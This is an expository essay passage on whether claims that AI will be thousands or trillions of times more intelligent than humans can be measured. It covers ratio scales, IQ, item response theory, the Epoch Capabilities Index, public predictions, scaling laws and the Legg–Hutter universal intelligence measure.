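Running processors more slowly is a more promising way to save energy. For one design of reversible logic, Sandberg's later post estimates that running at 3% of full speed cuts power use by a factor of about 1,000. With enough material, someone could then run 1,000 times as many processors on the same power and get about 30 times as much computing in total. Slower processors in a planet-sized mind would also lose fewer steps while waiting for distant signals.

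## What "times more intelligent" requires of a scale

A computer with the capacity of a trillion brains performs a trillion times as many operations per second as a computer with the capacity of one brain. This comparison is simple because operations can be counted, and zero means none. Psychologists and AI researchers also assign numbers to intelligence, but most of those numbers don't justify saying that one person or machine is twice, or a trillion times, as intelligent as another.

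### Twice as hot

Temperature in Celsius has the same problem. The number 20 is twice 10, but 20 °C and 10 °C are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, a ratio of 1.36. The apparent doubling comes from using water's freezing point as zero. Ratios of temperature differences are the same on both scales. A rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice a rise from 10 °C to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

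The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so 200 K is twice 100 K. The Rankine scale starts at the same point but has smaller degrees, so these temperatures become 360 and 180, and the ratio is still two. Measured from absolute zero, 20 °C is only about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

A British committee spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. In response, the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed classifying scales by how far one can change their numbers without making them less useful. Three of his types matter here (a and b are constants, and a is positive):

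| Scale | Harmless changes to a score x | What keeps its meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that preserves the order | Which of two things has more | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | ax + b | How one difference compares with another | Celsius, calendar dates |
| Ratio | ax | How many times more one thing has than another | Kelvin, length, counts |

"N times more intelligent" has a definite meaning only on a ratio scale. Such a scale needs a true zero, at which a system has no intelligence at all, and a unit that stays the same size at every level. Changing the unit then multiplies every score by the same constant, so the ratios stay the same. Without a true zero, people can get almost any ratio by moving the zero point. For example, adding 1,000 to scores of 10 and 20 turns "twice as much" into "about 1% more". Speed and the number of copies meet both requirements,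 so the difficulty is in measuring gains in quality.

Stevens thought that psychologists usually measured intelligence on ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the differences between people are small compared with the intelligence they all have, just as everyday temperatures are all far from absolute zero. That is reasonable for comparing schoolchildren, but a claim that a machine is "1000x smarter" than people depends on the zero that Stevens left undefined.

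### Why IQ does not work

An IQ score is based on a person's rank among people of the same age. Testers compare the person's answers with those of a large sample of people that age, work out what share of the sample the person outperformed, and find the matching point on a bell curve. By convention, the curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 15. Someone who outperforms about 97.7% of people is two standard deviations above the mean and gets 130.

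Psychologists could just as well have chosen a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Scores of 115 and 130 would then be 1 and 2, and the second person would seem twice as intelligent as the first. Both would seem infinitely more intelligent than the average person, who would score zero.

Even equal differences in IQ may not represent equal differences in intelligence. The gap between 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because the testers chose a bell curve, and they could have chosen a different curve without changing anyone's rank. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of Stevens's table that lists standard scores, which include IQ, among the interval scales with a question mark.

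The size of the human population also limits how high IQ can go. The best performer among eight billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of about 195. Most tests stop well below that, because a sample of a few thousand people cannot show who is one in a million. IQs above 195 have no defined meaning, though the formula for the bell curve still gives a rarity for them. An IQ of 6,455 would belong to one person in roughly 10^39,000, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

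According to a reader's summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that if we were told an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still not know what it could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that answered test questions with superhuman efficiency and did little else. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a real, small-scale case, a very small program from 2003 that scored fairly well on many IQ tests, although nobody would call it intelligent.

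Some writers convert IQ into multiples anyway. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) equates an IQ of over 1,000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, and concludes that humans would then be equivalent to 0.0001% of the total. One part in a million is 0.0001%, but nothing in the definition of IQ connects 1,000 points with a factor of a million rather than a thousand or a billion.

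### Scoring people and questions together

Someone who gets 20 questions right on a hard test may be more able than someone who gets 30 right on an easy one. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that test makers use, deals with this by placing people and questions on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability

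P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here e is about 2.718. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = e^(θ − b)

If a person's ability equals a question's difficulty, the odds of solving it are even. A person whose ability is two units above the difficulty has odds of about 7.4 to 1, or an 88% chance. Someone one unit more able has odds of 20 to 1, or 95%. On a question two units above the first person's ability, the two people's chances are 12% and 27%. The percentages change from question to question, but the second person's odds are always 2.7 times the first person's.

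This "2.7 times" is a real ratio, and it stays the same wherever we set the zero of the scale. We can also put ability on a ratio scale by writing A for e^θ and B for e^b, which makes the odds A/B. A has a true zero, at which a person never solves anything, and doubling A doubles the odds on every question.

However, test results can't establish that A, rather than θ, measures intelligence, because the two versions of the model predict the same answers from the same people. Someone who gains the same amount each year on the θ scale multiplies their ability by the same factor each year on the A scale, so whether ability grows steadily or exponentially depends on which version one prefers. The data do support the claim about odds, but only for solving questions like the ones on the test.

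### A trillion to one at chess

Chess ratings use nearly the same formula, with an opponent in place of the question. The stronger player's odds are

odds = 10^(rating gap / 400)

In chess ratings, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one, counting a draw as half a win. A player rated 2,800 therefore has odds of about 3,200 to one against a player rated 1,400. Those odds would be the same if the chess federation added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, so having double the rating doesn't make a player twice as good.

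Odds of a trillion (10^12) to one need a gap of 4,800 points, because each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The best human players have ratings a little above 2,800, so a program would need about 7,600 to have those odds against them. Nobody could check the odds by direct play, since a trillion games at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Statisticians would have to use a chain of opponents, such as 12 steps of 400 points each, and assume that the odds multiply along the chain.

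They may not multiply, because a player cannot do better than play perfectly. If a grandmaster could draw one game in a thousand against perfect play, no opponent's long-run results could justify a rating more than about 1,320 points above the grandmaster's. Match results are also relative to the other participants, as Hernández-Orallo (2016) notes in *AI Evaluation*, so a rating of 3,000 in one pool of players need not equal 3,000 in another.

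Odds can also exaggerate small advantages. If a tennis player wins 55% of the points against an opponent, the odds on each point are only 1.2 to 1. But the advantage accumulates over a match, so the player wins about 95% of best-of-five-set matches, odds of about 20 to 1. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because a match is longer than a point. A claim that one mind is "20 times better" than another could likewise depend on an unstated choice of contest length.

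### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this type for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, as in the Rasch model. It also assigns each benchmark a slope, which determines how fast scores rise as models improve.

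Epoch AI had to choose the zero and the unit of its index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties leaves the fit unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a constant and adjusting the slopes to match. These are the changes that Stevens allowed for an interval scale. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The current index instead assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

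The choice of scale has a large effect on ratios. On Epoch AI's current index, the ECI, GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scored 2.65, which was 35% or 46% higher, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI describes absolute ECI values as meaningless by themselves.

Differences are more useful than ratios. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress against the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and find that OpenAI's o1-mini was about half that jump above GPT-4. This comparison doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit, though they admit that people's intuitions about such jumps are vague.

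Ratios of odds are available too, but the slopes complicate them. The ECI formula gives

odds = e^(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If one model scores ten ECI points more than another, its odds are a little over twice as good on WeirdML and about eight times as good on ARC-AGI. Making the odds a trillion times better would take about 345 points on WeirdML and 132 on ARC-AGI. So even "a trillion times better odds" corresponds to different gaps in capability on different benchmarks, whereas in chess it corresponds to a single gap.

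Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but that other measures may not rise in step with it. At the index's launch, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, GPT-5, which scored 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have a time horizon about 16 times as long. Time horizons are lengths of time and so have a true zero, but it does not follow that GPT-5 was 16 times as intelligent, because a task that takes a person 16 times as long may be only somewhat harder.

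### Is ability a quantity at all?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic objection. He argues that whether an attribute is a quantity is a question of fact, and that psychologists have mostly assumed the answer. Length is easy to check, since two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod. Nobody can combine two people's abilities this way, and some attributes may have an order without having amounts. A critic can rank ten novels from worst to best without believing that the fifth has a particular number of units of quality.

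Michell partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. On that definition, anyone who follows a consistent rule is measuring something and need not ask whether it comes in amounts.

Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, have several replies. One is that a quantity does not have to be something we can physically add. Stevens himself claimed that someone with three suitable balances could make a set of standard weights without putting two weights in the same pan. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to identify a quantity from order alone. For example, a table might have a row for each person, a column for each question, and in each cell the person's chance of solving the question. If that chance depends only on ability minus difficulty, a person who has a better chance than another on one question must have a better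 chance on all of them. The trade-offs between ability and difficulty must also be consistent across the table. Psychologists can check for these patterns, so the assumption that ability is a quantity is testable.

Narens and Luce (1986) report that sufficiently regular measurements on the real numbers can have only three types of scale: ratio, interval and one between them. A successful measure of intelligence would be limited to these types if intelligence has the necessary regularity, but this mathematical result doesn't establish that it does.

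Other psychometricians argue that the Rasch model is a version of Luce and Tukey's idea that allows for chance, so data that fit the model are evidence of a quantity. Michell replies that this leads to a paradox. If people never made careless mistakes or lucky guesses, everyone would solve every question below their ability and fail every question above it, and the results would contain only an order. The model's equal units come from people's errors, and it seems odd that removing the errors should remove the evidence for a quantity.

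Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh responded in 2004 that scientists rarely test a hypothesis by itself. A psychometric model combines the assumption that an attribute is a quantity with other assumptions, and together they make predictions that can fail. This is a fair defence of psychometrics as a science, but it does little to support claims that one mind is several times more intelligent than another. The two versions of the Rasch model showed that a model can pass every test and still leave open whether ability is additive or multiplicative.

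Stevens accepted that averaging ordinal scores was strictly improper, but defended it on practical grounds because it often led to fruitful results. It often works because predictions such as who will pass a course depend mainly on the order of the scores, so a moderate distortion of the scale has little effect on them. The same distortion would invalidate a statement that one mind is a million times more intelligent than another.

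Some researchers have tried to build ratio scales directly, for instance by counting in bits. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) claim a ratio scale based on the share of the world's population that could solve a problem.

### One ability or many?

All these scales give each system a single number, which makes sense only if its abilities rise and fall together, as they mostly do among today's AI models. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and still 0.68 for those of different kinds.

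This is good evidence for a common factor, but not necessarily for a single ability. Among children aged four to fourteen, height and vocabulary also rise together, because both increase with age. Newer AI models tend to have more computing power and better training, which could improve unrelated skills at the same time. If developers focused only on one skill, the correlation could weaken.

AI models already show some signs of separate skills. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, found one large factor and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models high on the second factor were good at working as agents but worse at vision and, apparently, mathematics. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better at fixing software faults than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models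 tended to do the reverse. They call this weak evidence that the companies train for different things. If the pattern became strong enough to reverse the order of two models, it would violate Luce and Tukey's conditions.

When a system's skills are uneven, its overall score depends on how we combine its results. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, and system B scores 60 in both. Hernández-Orallo lists three common ways to combine results: average, best and worst performance. A and B have the same average, but A has the higher best score and B has the higher worst score. The average also depends on how we weight each skill. If mathematics counts twice as much as vision, A's average is 70 and B's is 60. If vision counts twice as much, A's average falls to 50 and B's stays at 60. No experiment can determine which weights are correct, because they reflect what we want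 the systems to do.

The problem is worse when we compare machines with people, because their strengths and weaknesses follow different patterns. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI's surprising errors do not by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent IQ test results do not show that it has broad abilities. Both warnings seem right. A calculator can multiply millions of times faster than a person, so it would score as superhuman on an average that gave multiplication enough weight.

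If a system does better than people at every task, it ranks above them whatever positive weights we give the tasks. But the size of its lead would still depend on those weights and on the scale for each task.

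## What "a trillion times more intelligent" could mean

Several well-known people have predicted how many times more intelligent than humans AI will become. Their figures range from a thousand to far more than a trillion, and few of these people have explained what their figure measures.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, gave both the largest figures and the fullest explanation. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he wrote that machines he called artilects, short for artificial intellects, could be "trillions of trillions of trillions of times" more intelligent than people. His later paper *The Artilect War* describes them as "trillions of trillions of times above the human level".

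He was counting bit flips, which are changes of a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. He credits the brain with 100 billion neurons, 10,000 connections for each neuron and at most ten signals per second on each connection, or 10^16 signals per second. An object the size of an orange contains about 10^24 atoms. If each atom stored one bit and flipped it every 10^-15 seconds, the object would perform 10^39 flips per second, which he rounds up to 10^40. Dividing by 10^16 gives 10^24, or a trillion trillion. For a machine the size of an asteroid, he gets 10^36. (He accepts that such dense machines would explode from their own heat unless they computed reversibly.)

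This calculation makes the big assumption that the flip of one atom is equivalent to a signal between two neurons, and it describes only hardware. In 2001, de Garis conceded that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence". The later paper promises a proof that artilects will have these mental capacities, but the argument still depends on someone finding out how to make the hardware intelligent.

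The inventor Ray Kurzweil also counted computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that the artificial intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He assumed 10^16 calculations per second for each brain and ten billion people, or 10^26 for humanity. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s, and the world to spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, a billion times as much.

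Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has changed his figure for how intelligent AI will become several times. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that he predicted a computer with an IQ 1,000 times the average person's. That would be an IQ of 100,000, hundreds of times higher than the point where the scale stops being meaningful. He next expected AI to be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity by 2030, according to Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). Eight months later, in SoftBank Group's *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (2024), he predicted a system "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans" in about ten years. *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) quoted him as "super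 serious" about creating it.

Son did not specify in the SoftBank report what would be ten thousand times greater. He hoped such a system would cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level, so he may have used the number to mean "enormously". Two years later, in his message to shareholders, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (2026), he still promised superintelligence but gave no multiple.

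Alexandr Wang's "1000x" also has no unit, and reporters have paraphrased it differently. Business Today describes superintelligence as 1,000 times "smarter and more capable" in every domain, while *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) mentions only capability. The difference matters because, if Wang is right, an AI system could become far more capable without becoming any smarter. He argued that the remaining obstacle to AI greatly surpassing people in every field is "no longer intelligence" but know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

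The table puts these claims on a common baseline by assuming that people's intelligence simply adds up, which is doubtful.

| Claim | Compared with | What he counted | Multiple of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis, 2001 | One brain | Bit flips per second | 10^36 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | All human brains | Calculations per second | 10^19 |
| Son, 2017 | The average person | IQ | 1,000 |
| Son, 2023 | All of humanity | Unclear | 80 billion |
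| Son, 2024 | Humans | Unclear | 10,000 |
| Wang, 2026 | Humans | Unclear | 1,000 |

On this baseline, Son's figure fell by a factor of eight million between October 2023 and June 2024. A trillion (10^12) is more than Son has ever claimed but much less than Kurzweil's figure.

### A trillion times what?

A mind that thought a trillion times faster than a person would fit about 31,700 years of thought into every second, roughly six times the span of written history. It would have to be microscopic to avoid long waits for signals to travel across it. Speed alone would let it do whatever a person could do with that much time and no new information. For example, it could work through a very long calculation, but it could not learn the result of an election before the votes were counted.

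A trillion copies of a system as capable as one person would be about 120 for every living person. They would outnumber everyone who has ever lived by more than eight to one, based on the Population Reference Bureau's estimate of 117 billion. They could do 2.7 billion years of work in a day, but only on jobs that they could divide among themselves. Copies tend to make the same mistakes on questions of judgement, so their combined vote would be hardly more reliable than that of the million copies discussed earlier.

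For memory, the answer depends on how much a person remembers. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A trillion times that would fill 125 million one-terabyte disks, and manufacturers already sell several times as much storage each year. The world's disks therefore passed a trillion times one person's memory some time ago, but nobody thinks they are a trillion times more intelligent. If we instead count one bit for each of de Garis's 10^15 connections, a trillion brains would hold 10^27 bits. At one bit per atom, storing them would take about a thousand of his oranges.

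A trillion brains' worth of raw computing is 10^27 FLOP/s by Carlsmith's middle estimate. Supplying it with today's chips would take more than 80 times the energy humanity now uses. The baseline matters here too, because the Nvidia cluster described earlier already performs about 13,000 brains' worth of arithmetic. A trillion times one brain is about 77 million times that cluster, while a trillion times the cluster would be about 13,000 trillion brains.

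### Twelve years of effective compute

Effective compute, which also includes gains from better algorithms, could grow a trillionfold much sooner than raw computing. This would take twelve years at the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues assume.

Of the three factors behind that rate, the 1.5 for computing per dollar is based on six decades of data, but the 2.5 for spending and the 3 for algorithms are based on only about one decade. Genewein and colleagues warn that the true rate could be significantly higher or lower.

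| What keeps growing | Yearly factor | Years to a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5 | 68 |
| Computing per dollar and spending | 3.75 | 21 |
| Computing per dollar and algorithms | 4 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 12 |
| All three, with a higher estimate for algorithms | 22.5 | 9 |

Growth in spending is the factor least likely to last. At 2.5 times a year, spending would grow about 60,000-fold in twelve years. If spending on AI hardware started at a thousandth of the world's economic output, it would end at 60 times today's output. Unless AI made the economy grow enormously, spending would have to level off well before then.

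Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI job to fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, just under $1,000 in ten, and less than a tenth of a cent in 20. The prices that companies charge for a given level of performance have recently fallen even faster, by between five and 13 times a year, partly because of competition.

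Over twelve years, better algorithms would contribute a factor of about 530,000. Being able to match AlexNet with 530,000 times less arithmetic doesn't necessarily mean a developer can build something 530,000 times better than AlexNet.

### What the extra computing buys

Extra computing power helps least with brute-force search, which means trying every possibility. Each additional bit in a password doubles the number of passwords to try, so 40 more bits multiply it by about 1.1 trillion. If a computer could try every 60-bit password in a day, one with a trillion times the power could try every 100-bit password in about the same time. It would still take up to 800,000 years to find a 128-bit password. In chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, the same increase would let a brute-force program look less than eight moves further ahead, counting both players' moves.

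A better method can achieve far more than a trillionfold increase in computing power. If a computer can find the shortest route through 20 cities by checking every possible route, a trillion times the power would let it handle only 28. Yet by 2006, mathematicians had found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter, using methods that ruled out vast numbers of routes without checking them. Genewein and colleagues argue that breakthroughs in AI have likewise come from searching more efficiently, for instance by learning to estimate how promising a position is, and that brute force fails on nearly every problem of realistic size.

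Extra computing does help a program to learn such estimates, and language models provide the best data on how much. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss changes with the amount of computation in its training. Loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the words that actually come next. They found that loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computation. A trillionfold increase would therefore divide the loss by

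(10^12)^0.05 = 10^0.6 ≈ 4

For example, if the loss fell from 3 to 0.75, the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 5% to 47%.

No model is likely to improve that much, because ordinary text is not so predictable. Even a perfect reader cannot know which word will end "My favourite colour is". Kaplan and colleagues recognised that their trend would have to level off. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, later fitted a formula that includes a floor:

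loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. They also found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that had taken about as much computation to train.

The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94. With a trillion times the computation, the part of the loss above the floor would shrink about 70-fold, a much larger factor than the 2020 law implies. But the total loss would fall by only about 13%, to just over 1.69.

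A 13% reduction in loss could be large or small in practice, depending on which words the model predicts better. Most words are easy to guess, so a model that got the crucial step of every proof right might have only a slightly lower loss than one that got every such step wrong. Loss is therefore a poor guide to how much more the better model could do.

The prediction also extends the formula far beyond the evidence for it. The training would need about a million times as much text as Chinchilla's, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, though future systems might generate their own data in simulations. Developers also now spend a large share of their computing on methods that neither formula covers, such as training models by trial and error and letting them reason for longer before they answer.

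### Small gains that open up new tasks

A modest gain in accuracy can decide whether a job succeeds. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete the job less than 2% of the time. If its error rate falls fourfold, to 1%, it will succeed about 37% of the time. That improvement matters to anyone who needs the job done, but someone who looked only at completed jobs might think the system had suddenly acquired a new ability. Genewein and colleagues mention analyses suggesting that some apparent leaps in AI come from this kind of scoring.

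The usual example of a small change with large effects is the step from chimpanzees to humans. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and its neurons are not noticeably faster, yet humans have built cities and landed on the Moon. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without simply being faster, though nobody can say exactly what the difference is. If a threefold increase in brain size can do so much, the small returns in the scaling formulas may be misleading.

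However, brain size explains only part of what humans have achieved. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but did not land on the Moon. The difference is the knowledge that each generation has since added to and passed on. The crucial step may have been gaining the ability to accumulate knowledge, and a species can take that step only once. AI systems that learn from human writing already benefit from that step.

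Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave another reason for caution in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for anything like science or engineering, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a huge gain in those abilities. AI developers already try to make their systems good at useful work, so they are less likely to have missed such an easy gain.

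I think the example shows that ability need not grow in proportion to the brain or computer that produces it. It is much weaker evidence that another leap of the same size is possible above human level. People can do algebra and chimpanzees cannot, but nobody can convert that difference in kind into a measure of how many times more intelligent people are.

A small lead could also matter when systems compete. Hutter suggests that a very advanced system that beat another by a tiny margin might take all the power or resources, much as a fraction of a second can decide a race. He calls the analogy weak, and it supports a claim about who wins rather than how intelligent the winner is.

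### Is a faster mind more intelligent?

Hutter's main argument is that an explosion in computing speed need not be an explosion in intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If someone doubled the speed of the minds and their world together, every conversation and experiment inside would go exactly as before. The inhabitants could notice the change only by looking out at the real world, where people would seem slower, though no less clever. If the speed kept rising fast enough, the inhabitants could live through an endless future in a finite amount of real time without becoming any more intelligent.

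If the minds speed up but the world does not, each mind has longer to think between events, so its decisions should improve, but it receives less information per hour of its own thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. If only the world speeds up, each mind has more information for every decision and less time to think about it.

A planetary superintelligence would be in the position of the faster minds, because the world around it would still run at its usual speed. Its extra speed would often count as extra ability. A chess program that searches for as long as its clock allows will usually play better on a faster computer, while one that looks up each move in a fixed table will just play the same moves sooner. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent. They would get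 identical scores on a test without a time limit, but the faster one could do far better on a timed test, so the answer depends on whether the test is timed.

If the extra computing goes into more minds instead, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society might, since an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear sign that decisions improve as more individuals take part.

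Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Even the fastest computer can't play noughts and crosses better than a player who never makes a mistake. Hutter favours a general measure of intelligence that runs from zero to one. On such a scale, a machine can score a trillion times as much as a person only if the person scores less than a trillionth.

Hutter also shows how easily a change of scale can create an explosion. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, approaches a maximum of 1. The score 1/(1 − I) then grows without limit. A program at I = 0.999999 is about twice as intelligent as one at 0.5 on the original scale, but 500,000 times as intelligent on the new one. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but he leaves open whether the real world is rich enough for intelligence to have no ceiling.

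People outside the simulated society could not settle the question by watching. At first they might record what happened and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually their instruments would pick up only crude properties such as heat. The society's messages might also look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information has no pattern left to find. This assumes the computers stay within a fixed amount of matter. If they kept spreading, Hutter expects outsiders would lose the competition for resources long before they could witness anything like infinite intelligence.

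Hutter doubts that intelligence has a ceiling and that humans are already near it, but he cannot rule it out. If both are true, people could follow what faster minds were doing by replaying a recording slowly enough. They would need 31,700 years, though, to watch one second in the life of a mind that ran a trillion times faster than their own.

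## Measures of intelligence that do not depend on human scores

The scale from zero to one that Hutter favours comes from his work with Shane Legg. They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and programs, so they could not base it on how people rank against each other, as IQ is. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't refer to people, but it also doesn't specify which environments to include or how much each should count.

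### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, answered both questions with a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score, and Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in a set E. The other terms are:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pressing buttons.
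- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards take the place of instructions, much as treats do in dog training.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including random ones, and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect, on average, in that environment.
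- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^−K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

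The limit on total reward addresses how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per round, while another gets only 0.2 per round as it explores for 80 rounds, then 1 per round after that. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Because an environment in E can give a total reward of at most 1 over its whole history, the way it spreads rewards over time determines how much the later rounds matter.

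Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. An agent that habitually expected 58 would do badly in simple environments, and their greater weight would lower its overall score substantially. An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment with millions of interacting parts is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

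### Two agents and three environments

A toy case shows how the score works. Imagine a box with a red button and a blue button, one of which is correct in each round. Pressing the correct button earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so a perfect run earns 1 in total. There are three kinds of box, and we assume that their complexities are 3, 5 and 10 bits:

- In the constant box, red is always correct.
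- In the alternating box, the correct buttons are red, blue, red, blue and so on.
- In the pi box, they follow the binary digits of π after the point, with red for 1 and blue for 0.

The first agent is a specialist that presses the digits of π whatever happens. The second is a learner. It starts with red, and then assumes that the shortest repeating pattern that fits the correct buttons so far will continue. (It can work out which button was correct from whether it earned anything.)

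| Box | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/8 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Alternating | 1/32 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Pi | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Score (weighted sum) | | 0.033 | 0.149 |

The learner loses a quarter of the reward in the alternating box because it presses red again in the second round. Its score is

1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0.75 + 1/1,024 × 0.37 ≈ 0.149

This is about 4.6 times the specialist's score, even though the specialist performs perfectly in the most complex environment. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a very basic program that kept a table of which actions had led to reward, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

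### AIXI and the ceiling

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. AIXI starts by giving each environment μ in E the weight 2^−K(μ). As it gains experience, it adjusts these weights according to how well each environment predicted what happened. Before each action, it considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

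In the toy case, an agent that reasoned like this about the three boxes would press red first, because both of the simpler boxes start with red. If red was wrong, it would know that it had the pi box and would make no more mistakes. It would score 0.1489, against 0.1488 for the learner. So no agent in this small world could be even 0.1 per cent more intelligent than the learner.

The full measure also has an upper limit. Legg and Hutter use a reference machine on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, so by a theorem of information theory the weights add up to at most 1. The total reward in any environment is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. A machine could therefore score a trillion times higher than a human only if the human scored below 10^−12.

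A human would score that low only by being remarkably bad at simple environments. An agent that earned the full reward in one environment described by a 39-bit program, and none elsewhere, would already score about 1.8 × 10^−12. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. They are less sure about complex ones, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wonder whether some learning programs might do nearly as well as people there. But 39 bits is only about five characters of text, and the reference machine determines whether a program that short can describe any environment in which a person could do well.

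Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, call the endpoint of machine intelligence Universal AI and say its theory is well understood. But nobody can build it, because no computer can run AIXI, its formal model.

### Three objections

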